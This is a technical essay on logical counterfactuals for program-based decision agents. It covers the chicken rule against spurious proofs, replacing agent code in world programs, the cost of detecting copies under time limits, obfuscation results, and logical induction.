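Slepnev calls the first step playing "chicken with the universe". In Newcomb's problem, the text of the world program is enough to prove that one-boxing implies 1,000,000 and two-boxing implies 1,000. If the theory also proved that one-boxing implies 42, it would prove that the agent does not one-box. The agent would then one-box because of the first step, so the theory would have proved a false statement.

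Slepnev originally wrote that this would make the theory inconsistent. After a reader corrected him, he changed "inconsistent" to "unsound", meaning that the theory proves something false. An unsound theory can be consistent, so the argument relies on the theory being sound, which is a stronger assumption than consistency.

Some such rule seems unavoidable, even though this one looks like a trick. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, announced a paper by Benson-Tilsen on agents that search for proofs in a simple order known to them. He showed that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that such agents behave optimally.

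The basic reason is Löb's theorem. Suppose PA can prove that an agent doesn't take action a whenever PA proves it won't. Then, by the theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take a, so the agent never takes it, even in a world where a earns the highest reward. Proof-based UDT largely follows the rule of taking any action that PA proves it won't take, without stating that rule, because PA then also proves, vacuously, that the action leads to the best outcome.

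The 2011 agent can consult a halting oracle, which it uses only to find out what the theory proves. Because of the oracle, a proof in PA can't establish the agent's action by simply running its code, as it could for an ordinary program. In the comments, Nesov considered getting the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that can't be analyzed within the theory. But he noted that anyone who could find every instance of the agent in order to replace it would already have solved the problem.

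### Other ways to exclude spurious proofs

Readers of the 2011 post suggested several tests that would make the chicken rule unnecessary. One was to reject a statement if its shortest proof works by proving that the agent doesn't take the action. Slepnev answered that someone could adjust the formal theory to make some proofs longer than others, so the agent's behavior would depend on how the theory lists its proofs.

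Another suggestion was to have the agent occasionally act at random, so that no action is ever impossible. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem normally takes both boxes, but each call to it independently gives the opposite answer 1% of the time. When the agent one-boxes, the prediction was still two-boxing in 99% of cases. One-boxing is then worth 10,000 on average and two-boxing 11,000, so two-boxing again looks better. If the random errors always occurred in both calls together, one-boxing would be worth 1,000,000. Slepnev thought it unrealistic to assume that separate copies share their random errors. Modeling such a link would also require knowing which programs are copies.

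*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where even the chicken rule doesn't help. Action 2 earns 5. Action 1 earns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this implies 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is almost certainly consistent, action 1 seems to be worth 10. But PA can prove that it implies 0:

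1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that taking action 1 implies 10.
2. PA can check that proof and see how the agent responds to it, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the world returns 10, which happens only if PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and the world returns 0.

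If PA is consistent, it has no proof that action 1 implies 10, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Comparing proof lengths would favor the wrong value, since only the wrong value has a proof. The chicken rule never applies, because PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1. Such a proof would show that PA fails to prove something. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA would again have proved its own consistency.

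### Chance, computing power and other agents

Proof-based UDT can choose well only if it can prove that an action leads to a good outcome. If the outcome depends on a coin toss, no such proof exists. A world program can get around this by running both branches and returning the average, but then somebody has to write the probabilities into it. Supplying them is harder when the agent is unsure about a mathematical fact, such as the result of a calculation too long to run. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent could calculate its expected utility conditional on taking a given action. But that requires a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which Dai's unspecified subroutine was supposed to supply, and it brings back the problem of conditioning on an action that has probability zero.

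Soares and Fallenstein accept that proof-based UDT requires a halting oracle, because they intend it as a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm. Slepnev's 2010 version could in principle run on an ordinary computer, but it would have too many possible proofs to search. There are about 10<sup>170</sup> texts of 100 characters in a 50-symbol alphabet, and a useful proof may be much longer. A reader doubted that it could solve even the toy version of Newcomb's problem. Slepnev agreed that the method was completely impractical, and suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from others, for instance by reading books on game theory. This can be dangerous, since the agent in his 2012 example loses 5 by accepting a valid proof from another program.

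Other agents that search for proofs cause a further problem, because what they do may depend on their search failing. PA can't prove outright that a search for a proof in PA will fail, since this would establish PA's own consistency. An agent that relies on PA may therefore be unable to prove what any of its actions leads to. According to the discussion below the 2011 post, the Prisoner's Dilemma is trivial for two identical agents with identical payoffs and moderately difficult if their algorithms differ. The participants had "no foothold at all" on the case where the agents' payoffs differ.

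Finding all the relevant proofs is not always enough either. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, where a human and a proof-based UDT agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to respond sensibly. The agent proves that writing 1 earns 1 dollar and that any higher number earns nothing, so it writes 1. None of these proofs is spurious, but the human gets 9 dollars because the agent can predict him so well.

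## When replacement and proof give the same answer

Under certain conditions, searching for proofs and replacing code allow exactly the same conclusions. This claim comes from the comments on *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, the post mentioned earlier in the discussion of the Game of Life. The post proposes a way to evaluate actions without supposing anything contradictory. The agent imagines its world with a different agent in its place, one that returns action a in the present situation and otherwise behaves as the original does. Predictors in the imagined world predict this new agent. Its code makes it return a, so no one has to assume that it does.

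A commenter replied that the difficulty lies in what it means to replace every instance of a program that may also occur in other, logically equivalent forms. In reavowed's view, this was a separate problem from the contradictory suppositions he hoped to avoid. The commenter thought that they were the same problem, and gave two statements as logically equivalent. If A is the agent program and B is the world program, these are:

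- (i) "A() = 1 implies B() = 2" is provable.
- (ii) There is a program C, provably equivalent to B, that returns 2 if we replace all exact instances of A inside it with 1.

### From a proof to a program and back

The commenter gave no proof of the equivalence, but there is a short one. Suppose that (i) holds, and let C be this program:

```
def C():
    if A() == 1:
        return 2
    return B()
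```

1. If A returns 1, C returns 2. By (i), B also returns 2.
2. If A returns anything else, C runs B and returns the same result.
3. Peano arithmetic (PA) can go through both cases, so C is provably equivalent to B.
4. Replacing A with 1 turns the condition into `1 == 1`, so the edited program returns 2.

This C is hardly a natural way to rewrite B, since it has the answer written into it, but (ii) requires only that some such program exists.

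Now suppose that (ii) holds. PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that A returns 1. Replacing A with 1 inside C then swaps a part for another part with the same output, so C and the edited program return the same thing. (*Program Equivalence* sets out this principle as a series of formal lemmas for a small programming language.)
2. The edited program returns 2, which PA can verify by following its run. So C returns 2.
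3. C is equivalent to B, so B returns 2.

The first half of the proof assumes that A halts. Suppose that A loops forever and B is just `return 5`. PA can prove that A never returns 1, so (i) holds because its premise is false. But (ii) requires a C that returns 5 before the replacement and 2 after it. If C returns 5, its run never calls A, since that call would never end. Replacing A therefore doesn't change what C returns, so (ii) fails.

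The second half assumes that C runs A's code but never reads it as data. Suppose A returns 1, B is again `return 5`, and C returns 5 if A's text has a certain hash, which it does, and 2 otherwise. C is then provably equivalent to B. Replacing A's text with that of a constant program changes the hash, so C returns 2. In this case (ii) holds but (i) does not, because A does return 1 and B returns 5.

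### A program that returns any value

The freedom to choose C troubled reavowed. Suppose that A returns a, and let B′ be a version of B in which some other program that returns a stands in for every exact instance of A. For any number x, he defined

$$C() = B'() + x\,(A() - a)$$

The second term is zero, so C is provably equivalent to B. Replacing A with 1 leaves B′ unchanged, because B′ no longer contains A, but turns the second term into x(1 − a). If a is not 1, the edited program can return any value, depending on x.

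In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the agent takes both boxes, so `agent()` returns 2 and `world()` returns 1,000. If `agent2()` is a rewritten version of the agent, the construction gives this program:

```
def C():
    prediction = agent2()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent2()
    result = opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
    return result + x * (agent() - 2)
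```

To find out what one-boxing is worth, we replace `agent()` with 1. The edited program returns 1,000 − x:

| x | Value of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| −999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 958 | 42 |
| −999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The first value is correct, but nothing in Newcomb's problem favors −999,000 over any other x. Replacing `agent()` with 2 gives 1,000 for every x, which is correct because the agent does return 2.

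For a one-boxing agent, the last line of C becomes `result + x * (agent() - 1)`, which gives two-boxing a value of 1,000,000 + x. If x = 1,000, this value is 1,001,000, which is what a causal decision theorist would expect from two-boxing when the opaque box is full. But the correct value of two-boxing in this world program is 1,000.

This is the problem of spurious proofs, stated in terms of programs. Proving that C is equivalent to B requires proving that A() − a is zero, which means proving what the agent does. Choosing x then amounts to choosing which utility to derive from the false premise "A() = 1".

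An agent that searched for such programs would have some of the protection that Slepnev's agent has. Suppose it finds many programs equivalent to its world, tries each action in each of them, and takes the action with the highest value it has seen. If a program C gave that value u for action b, the agent returns b. Replacing the agent with b in C then doesn't change C's result, so C returns u. If the equivalence proofs are sound, the world also returns u, so the agent can never find a program that gives a higher value than the world can return. An outside analyst has no such protection, because the agent doesn't act on what the analyst finds.

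### Replacing only what is already in the world program

To exclude added terms such as x(A() − a), reavowed proposed a stricter version of (ii). C must be made from B only by replacing subprograms that are provably equivalent to A with a constant program that returns 1. He pointed out that if B contains neither A nor anything equivalent to it, C must be identical to B, whatever A returns. He asked whether this version had the same problem.

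It does, although the damage is smaller. Since A halts, PA can prove that A() = a by following A's execution step by step, and the new rule replaces the literal `a` too, as in the earlier bonus example.

Take the Newcomb program from the first section, and suppose that the agent takes one box. To evaluate two-boxing, the rule replaces both calls to the agent and also both of the literals that the program compares them with:

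```
def world():
    prediction = 2
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 2 else 0
    choice = 2
    return opaque if choice == 2 else opaque + 1000
```

This returns 1,000,000, so the two actions appear equally good. Slepnev's program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes the same problem but checks whether the agent's output is 2. It contains no literal 1, so the rule replaces only the calls and gives the correct 1,000. With a two-boxing agent, the rule gives the right value for one-boxing in the first program and the wrong one in Slepnev's, so whether it works depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison.

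The proposal could also mean that the analyst may choose which equivalent subprograms to replace. With a one-boxing agent, the program above has four such subprograms, so there are 16 ways to choose. Four of the resulting programs return 1,000,000, four return 1,001,000, four return 1,000 and four return 0. The analyst can still get all four combinations of box contents and choices, including the two that no agent can bring about, but can no longer get an arbitrary number.

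### How much of the agent's code a proof may use

Both versions fail because PA can run A and learn what it returns. So perhaps proofs should not have full access to the agent's code. At one extreme, they may use the text of B but nothing about A except that it returns the same action at every call. "A() = 1 implies B() = u" is then provable exactly when ordinary call-site replacement gives u:

- If the edited program returns u, a proof can follow its run step by step, using the supposition A() = 1 at each call.
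- If there is a proof, it uses nothing specific to A, so it remains valid when the constant 1 takes A's place throughout. The premise becomes 1 = 1, and the proof now shows that the edited program returns u.

Each action therefore has at most one provable utility if PA proves only true statements. Newcomb's problem is an example of this extreme if the world program predicts the action by calling `agent()`.

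One answer to reavowed's question describes a similar case in practice, in which an agent with ten possible actions may run ten simulations, one for each action. At most one of them can depict a future that contains the agent as it really is, so the agent has to remove from the other nine any information that would let the simulator infer that the simulated agent differs from the real one. The world model of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, cannot lead to this kind of contradiction because it contains no direct representation of the program's hardware or utility function. According to the answer, the drawback is that an agent built this way is indifferent to protecting its utility function.

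At the other extreme, proofs may use everything about A and have any length. PA can then prove that A returns a, so "A() = b implies B() = u" is provable for every other action b and every utility u. Only claims about the action the agent takes are still informative. Nesov similarly noted in the discussion of Slepnev's post that an agent that can figure out what it decides can, by default, produce spurious arguments for any decision.

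These extremes also explain the disagreement in the thread. Plain call-site replacement involves no contradictory suppositions, so reavowed was right to treat the search for copies as a separate problem. But a search that may use any proof of equivalence runs into the same contradictions, as the commenter said.

A useful rule would lie somewhere between the extremes. It would have to let a proof use the fact that another program is a copy of the agent without letting the proof work out what either of them returns. Consider `world2()`, where `agent2()` makes the prediction, and suppose that both programs in fact return 2. What an analyst can prove about one-boxing depends on what the proof may use:

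| What the proof may use | Provable value of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| The code of `agent2()` | 0 |
| The fact that the outputs match, but neither program's code | 1,000,000 |
| The fact that the outputs match, and the code of `agent2()` | Every number |
| The code of both programs | Every number |

Only the second row gives the intended answer. In the third row, the proof runs `agent2()`, gets 2, and derives that `agent()` also returns 2. Someone therefore has to list the known copies and close off their code as well as the agent's own. The second row also assumes that the two programs match, because a proof that can't use either program's code can't show that they do.

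### Limits on proofs and on rewriting

A limit on proof length can let proofs use the agent's code without revealing its decision. Suppose `agent()` takes a million steps and `agent2()` is the same program with its variables renamed. A proof that follows the agent's run needs about a million lines, but a proof that the two programs match can simply compare their texts. A limit of 10,000 lines may therefore exclude the first proof and still allow the second.

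The limit has to apply to the proof rather than to the size of C, because reavowed's construction adds only one short term to the program, but proving that this term is zero can take a long time. The two methods also nearly agree under a limit. The first half of the equivalence argument adds only a few lines to the proof it starts from. The second half adds a few lines plus a record of the edited program's run, so it adds more when the world takes a long time to compute.

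However, a proof of what the agent returns doesn't have to follow its run step by step. If an agent counts to a million and then returns 2 whatever the count was, a short proof can skip the counting. If the agent's whole code is `return 2`, the proof takes one line, so any limit that allows useful proofs also allows spurious ones. Slepnev's agent is better protected against spurious proofs because it checks every proof up to its limit, which makes its run far longer than any of those proofs. A proof that follows the whole run therefore never fits within the limit, but one that skips steps still can, as the spurious proof that Slepnev built with Löb's theorem shows.

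Another option is that the analyst could rewrite B using only rules that are valid whatever A returns. Adding x(A() − A()) to a program is then allowed and harmless, because replacing A with 1 gives x(1 − 1), which is still zero. Adding x(A() − a) is not allowed, because that term is zero for only one value of A(). With this restriction, the edited C always returns the same utility as the edited B, so no spurious values can appear. But no such rule can turn `agent2()` into `agent()`, so the method is call-site replacement again.

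To recognize `agent2()`, the analyst needs rules for simplifying the code inside both programs, like those for finding a normal form. Running a program without inputs is also a sequence of simplifications, such as adding two constants or carrying out one more round of a loop. An analyst who applies the rules for long enough therefore reduces the agent's code to the literal `2`, which brings back the spurious values, but one who stops too early misses copies. The right place to stop depends on the agent. One simplification reduces `return 3 - 1` to its answer, while a long deliberation may take many, giving the analyst time to recognize a copy before reaching the answer.

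Such a limit is easier to set when the agent takes an input, because code that depends on an unspecified input does not simplify to a single number. The analyst can often reduce two such programs to the same form without learning what either returns in the case at hand. However, the analyst must keep the input unspecified while looking for copies. If the rules can use the actual observation, the agent is a constant program again, and enough simplification reveals its action.

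Taylor's view that different actions go with different source code offers another way to block the inference. According to *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, a spurious argument first has to prove which action the agent will take, by showing what its source code outputs. On Taylor's view, such a proof doesn't show what would follow from a different action. The proof can use all of the agent's code, but the agent then needs another way to learn which other code goes with each action.

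## Whether undecidability matters for agents with limited resources

Rice's theorem rules out a test that recognizes copies among all possible programs, but no agent meets all possible programs. One view is therefore that undecidability doesn't matter for real decisions. Real machines are finite, people often know which programs are copies because they made them, and a decision needs only one proof about one case. Another view is that the difficulty remains in practice, because a problem that a time limit makes decidable can still take too long to solve. A third view is that decidability is irrelevant, because even a perfect test for equal output wouldn't tell an analyst what to replace.

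### One proof about one case

If a factory installs the same program in two robots, each robot can learn from the factory's records that the other is a copy, without analyzing any code. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma and in Nesov's `world2()`, the problem description provides this information. Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from proving such a fact about the one world it is in, and every proof it will ever need could be short.

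This is a good reason not to worry about most examples in the literature. But records are better evidence that programs are copies than that they are unrelated. When an agent leaves a program unchanged, it treats that program as independent of its choice, and the factory's records can't confirm that independence for a predictor that a stranger wrote.

The appeal to finite machines is weaker. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2<sup>b</sup> states, and a deterministic machine that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever. An analyst can therefore find out whether it halts by running it for 2<sup>b</sup> steps, but with one kilobyte of memory that number has 2,467 digits, which is too many steps to run in practice.

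There are also only finitely many programs of any given length, so a table with the right answer for each exists. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues note in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that time-limited versions of the halting problem often become trivial if the size of the program is constant, but that the size should not be treated as constant when programs are themselves the inputs. To build a table for programs of 100 characters, someone would have to work out about 10<sup>170</sup> entries.

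### What a time limit does to the halting argument

The proof that no perfect copy detector exists used a program that runs `M` and then does what the agent `S` does. Adding a clock gives a program that always halts:

```
def T_clocked(x, y):
    if halts_within(M_TEXT, LIMIT):
        return S(x, y)
    return 3 - S(x, y)
```

This program is a copy of `S` if `M` halts within `LIMIT` steps, and otherwise it does the opposite of `S` on every offer. An analyst can always find out which by running `M` for `LIMIT` steps, so the problem is decidable. However, no detector that is always right can be much faster than this. Suppose that `is_copy` is such a detector, and let `M` be:

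```
def M():
    if is_copy(T_CLOCKED_TEXT):
        while True: pass
```

1. Suppose that `is_copy` returns `True` within the limit. Then `M` loops forever, `T_clocked` does the opposite of `S`, and the detector is wrong.
2. Suppose that it returns `False` with a few steps to spare. Then `M` stops in time, `T_clocked` is a copy, and the detector is wrong again.
3. A detector that is always right must therefore take about `LIMIT` steps or more.

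Each extra digit in `LIMIT` makes the program one character longer and multiplies the required time by ten, so the time grows exponentially with the length of the program. A limit of 10<sup>20</sup> takes only 21 digits to write, but at a billion steps per second a detector would need more than 3,000 years. (As with `T`, replacing the calls to `S` would work, but the author could write out the agent's arithmetic instead.)

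How much undecidability matters depends on who has more computing power. If the whole world program finishes within a billion steps, an outside analyst with a little more time can run everything in it. But an agent inside the world may have only a million steps while a predictor there has a hundred million, so the predictor can run a program `M` that the agent can't.

A worst case might also never come up, since somebody has to write `M` to defeat a particular detector. But cryptography makes it easy to produce hard cases. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. Suppose that `G` stretches 200 bits into 400, and that `x` has 200 bits:

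```
def S_lock(x, y):
    if G(x) == LOCK:
        return 3 - S(x, y)
    return S(x, y)
```

If the author picks `LOCK` at random from all 400-bit strings, the chance that some `x` produces it is less than one in 10<sup>60</sup>, so `S_lock` is almost certainly a copy. If the author instead picks a secret number `k` and sets `LOCK` to `G(k)`, `S_lock` reverses its answer when `x` is `k`. Anyone who could efficiently tell the two cases apart could also tell the generator's output from a random string.

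The agent can usually ignore this kind of doubt. `S_lock` gives the same answer as `S` unless the secret offer arrives, and the agent only needs to know about the offer it has received.

### Copies that someone has hidden

Newcomb's predictor might have a reason to hide a copy of the agent, since an agent that fails to recognize the copy takes both boxes and costs her only 1,000 dollars. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a twin gains nothing by hiding that it is a copy, because both players then defect. But an unrelated program could gain by posing as a copy, since it gets a payoff of 3 if it defects while the deceived agent cooperates.

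An *obfuscator* is a program that rewrites other programs to make them unintelligible without changing what they compute. The strongest version would turn a program into a "virtual black box", so that anything one could efficiently work out from the rewritten text, one could also work out just by running the program on chosen inputs. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their argument starts with two programs that share two secret strings, α and β:

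1. The program C returns β on the input α, and a string of zeros on every other input.
2. The program D takes the text of another program, runs it on α for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.
3. Anyone who has both texts, however scrambled, can run D on the text of C and get 1. If C were a program that always returns zeros, they would almost certainly get 0.
4. Someone who can only choose inputs and see the results would have to guess a secret to notice any difference. If each secret has 100 bits, a single guess succeeds about once in 10<sup>30</sup> tries.

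Someone who has the programs' text can therefore learn something that they could not learn by running the programs. Barak and colleagues combine C and D into one program and use encryption to extend the result to circuits. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, they construct a family of circuits whose original source code can be recovered from any equivalent circuit.

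An agent from this family would be hard to copy in secret. An analyst could run the recovery algorithm on a suspicious circuit, and if the result wasn't the agent's own source, the circuit couldn't be a copy. If the result was the agent's source, the circuit might still differ from the agent on some input. But a predictor in Newcomb's problem needs only the agent's answer in one situation, so it can leave out the special inputs that make recovery possible. It then isn't equivalent to the agent, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't help find copies of ordinary agents outside this family.

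Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell an obfuscated version of one from an obfuscated version of the other. For years, every proposed method relied on new assumptions, several of which cryptographers then broke. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction based on four assumptions with a longer history:

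- In certain algebraic groups, given g<sup>x</sup> and g<sup>y</sup>, it is hard to tell g<sup>xy</sup> from a random element.
- Linear equations with a small random error in each one are hard to tell from random numbers.
- The same is true if only a few of the equations have errors, but those errors can be of any size.
- There is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits.

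The construction needs these problems to stay hard even for attackers with more than polynomial time. Nobody has proved that they do, and a large quantum computer would break the first assumption. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) describes the main open question in the field as whether a version that resists quantum computers exists. The current lattice-based candidates need non-standard assumptions, many of which have failed.

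Other work has extended both the positive and the negative results. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obfuscate Turing machines with inputs of any length. The guarantee covers pairs of machines whose equivalence can be proved in Cook's PV, a weak theory of arithmetic. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for a wide class of programs when the analyst may have extra information. That class includes every family of pseudorandom functions.

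Indistinguishability obfuscation could make a copy of the agent in Newcomb's problem very hard to detect. Suppose `agent2()` in `world2()` returns 2, and its author writes it as a circuit and obfuscates it. Someone else takes the literal `2`, adds useless gates until it is the same size, and obfuscates that. The two original circuits have the same size and compute the same function, so no efficient analyst can tell the obfuscated versions apart. Yet one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 if the prediction comes from the disguised copy and 0 if it comes from the disguised literal.

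Whoever made the copy can still prove that it is one by publishing the original program and the random choices that the obfuscator made. Anyone can then run the obfuscator again and get the same text. So there is a short proof that the prediction comes from a copy, but the agent may have no practical way to find it by itself. Knowing how a program was made is most useful when the agent can't learn anything from its code.

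### What an equality test leaves out

The disguised literal also supports the view that testing for equal output is a mistake. Even a perfect test would show only that the agent, the disguised copy and the disguised literal all return 2, which doesn't distinguish the copy from the literal. The same problem arose earlier with the bonus, but here the analyst can't resolve it by reading the code.

More computing power doesn't always help. Barak and colleagues point out that an obfuscator with unlimited time could return the alphabetically first circuit of the right size that computes the right function. It would return the same text for `agent2()` and for the padded literal. The two cases would then differ only in the history of the text, so an analyst who wanted to treat them differently would need to know that history, as in Kosoy's proposal to identify agents by their origin.

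However, a better relation than equality would not make the halting problem go away. Consider a predictor that uses a copy of the agent only if `M` halts in time:

```
def predictor():
    if halts_within(M_TEXT, LIMIT):
        return agent2()
    return 1
```

If `M` halts in time, the prediction depends on the agent's decision. Otherwise, it is constant. An analyst with a perfect definition of dependence would still have to find out whether `M` halts within `LIMIT` steps. Without the limit, no algorithm could always determine whether `M` halts, as with the earlier opponent that runs `M` before the agent's text. The analyst needs the right definition before a test can be useful, but applying that definition can be just as hard as testing for equality.

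### Acting on the probability of a copy

An agent that can't find out whether its opponent is a copy can still estimate how likely it is. Suppose that the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma is a copy with probability p, and otherwise acts independently and cooperates with some probability q. If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 from a copy and 2q on average from an independent opponent:

$$2p + (1-p)\,2q$$

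If it defects, it gets 1 from a copy. From an independent opponent it gets 3q + (1 − q), which is 2q + 1:

$$p + (1-p)(2q+1)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$2p - p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

So the agent should cooperate when p is above one half, the same threshold as before. The value of q doesn't affect this threshold because defecting against an independent opponent gains the agent 1, whatever that opponent does.

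This agrees with the earlier result for Soares and Fallenstein's noisy copy, which matches the agent's move 80% of the time. The noisy copy behaves like an opponent that is an exact copy with probability 60% and otherwise tosses a fair coin, since the coin matches the agent's move in half of the remaining 40% of cases. The formula gives cooperating an advantage of 0.2, the difference between the 1.6 and 1.4 found earlier.

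With other payoffs, q can matter. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 3, the agent needs p above one half when an independent opponent always defects, but above two thirds when that opponent always cooperates.

The agent can use the same calculation to decide how much effort to spend looking for a proof. The agent loses 1 if it makes either mistake, so a perfect test is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is 0.1 when p = 90%, and never more than 0.5. An agent that has to pay for its computing time should often act on its estimate instead of continuing to search.

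The estimate also has to allow for deception. If more than half of the programs that look like copies are fakes, looking like a copy is not enough reason to cooperate.

### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Whether a program is a copy is usually a mathematical fact, so an agent can assign a 60% probability to the program being a copy only if the agent is uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that there was no satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty.

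The best-known attempt since then is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as a prediction market for the sentences of formal mathematics. The price of a sentence serves as its probability, and a theorem prover gradually proves more sentences. At each stage, traders' bets are valued under every way of labeling sentences true or false that is logically consistent with what the prover has shown so far. For example, suppose a trader holds two bets, one that pays a dollar if P is true and one that pays a dollar if Q is true. Once the prover has shown that P and Q are not both true, the two bets are together worth at most one dollar. This lets even unprovable sentences have prices above zero, and makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

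Such a market could give a probability to "this program always agrees with `S`" long before anyone finds a proof. Traders who noticed that the program looked like `S` with its variables renamed would push the price up.

The market is much less helpful about actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose that an agent nearly always defects, and that "the agent cooperates" has a price of 0.001. Suppose also that "the agent cooperates and the opponent is a copy" has a price of 0.00001. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 1% probability that the opponent is a copy if the agent cooperates. If the agent defects, let the probability be 90%, and let an independent opponent cooperate half the time:

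| Probability of a copy if the agent cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 1.10 |

The agent defects, although it is 90% sure that it faces a copy. Traders have little to gain from correcting the mistake, because doing so would change a price by less than a thousandth of a dollar. The agent also never cooperates to find out what would happen. As *Embedded Agency* notes, a bad estimate of what an action leads to can remove the feedback that would correct the estimate. If the prover shows that the agent defects, the price of "the agent cooperates" falls to zero, and the earlier division-by-zero problem returns.

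Uncertainty about hardware doesn't solve this. *Embedded Agency* imagines an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent might avoid the right path because it expects to be insane if it ever goes there.

Forcing the agent to try each action now and then produces real evidence, but only about what happens when it acts at random, which can differ from what would happen if it took the action as a policy. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that sometimes acts at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not punish a rare random theft, either because they can't predict it or because they don't think it worth punishing, but they would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal. Independent random errors misled the agent in the same way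 in the earlier Newcomb example.

The formula 2p − 1 avoids dividing by the probability of an action because it uses the same p for both actions. In effect, the agent considers two world programs, one where the opponent is a copy and one where it is independent, replaces its own code in each, and averages the results using p. The agent can therefore use its uncertainty about whether a program is a copy instead of testing whether it is one, but only after someone has decided what to replace in each world program. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent's control over merely similar programs should fall off sharply as they become less correlated with it, but leaves open how this would work. It also lists reasoning about actions the agent can prove it won't take as a major open problem in decision theory.
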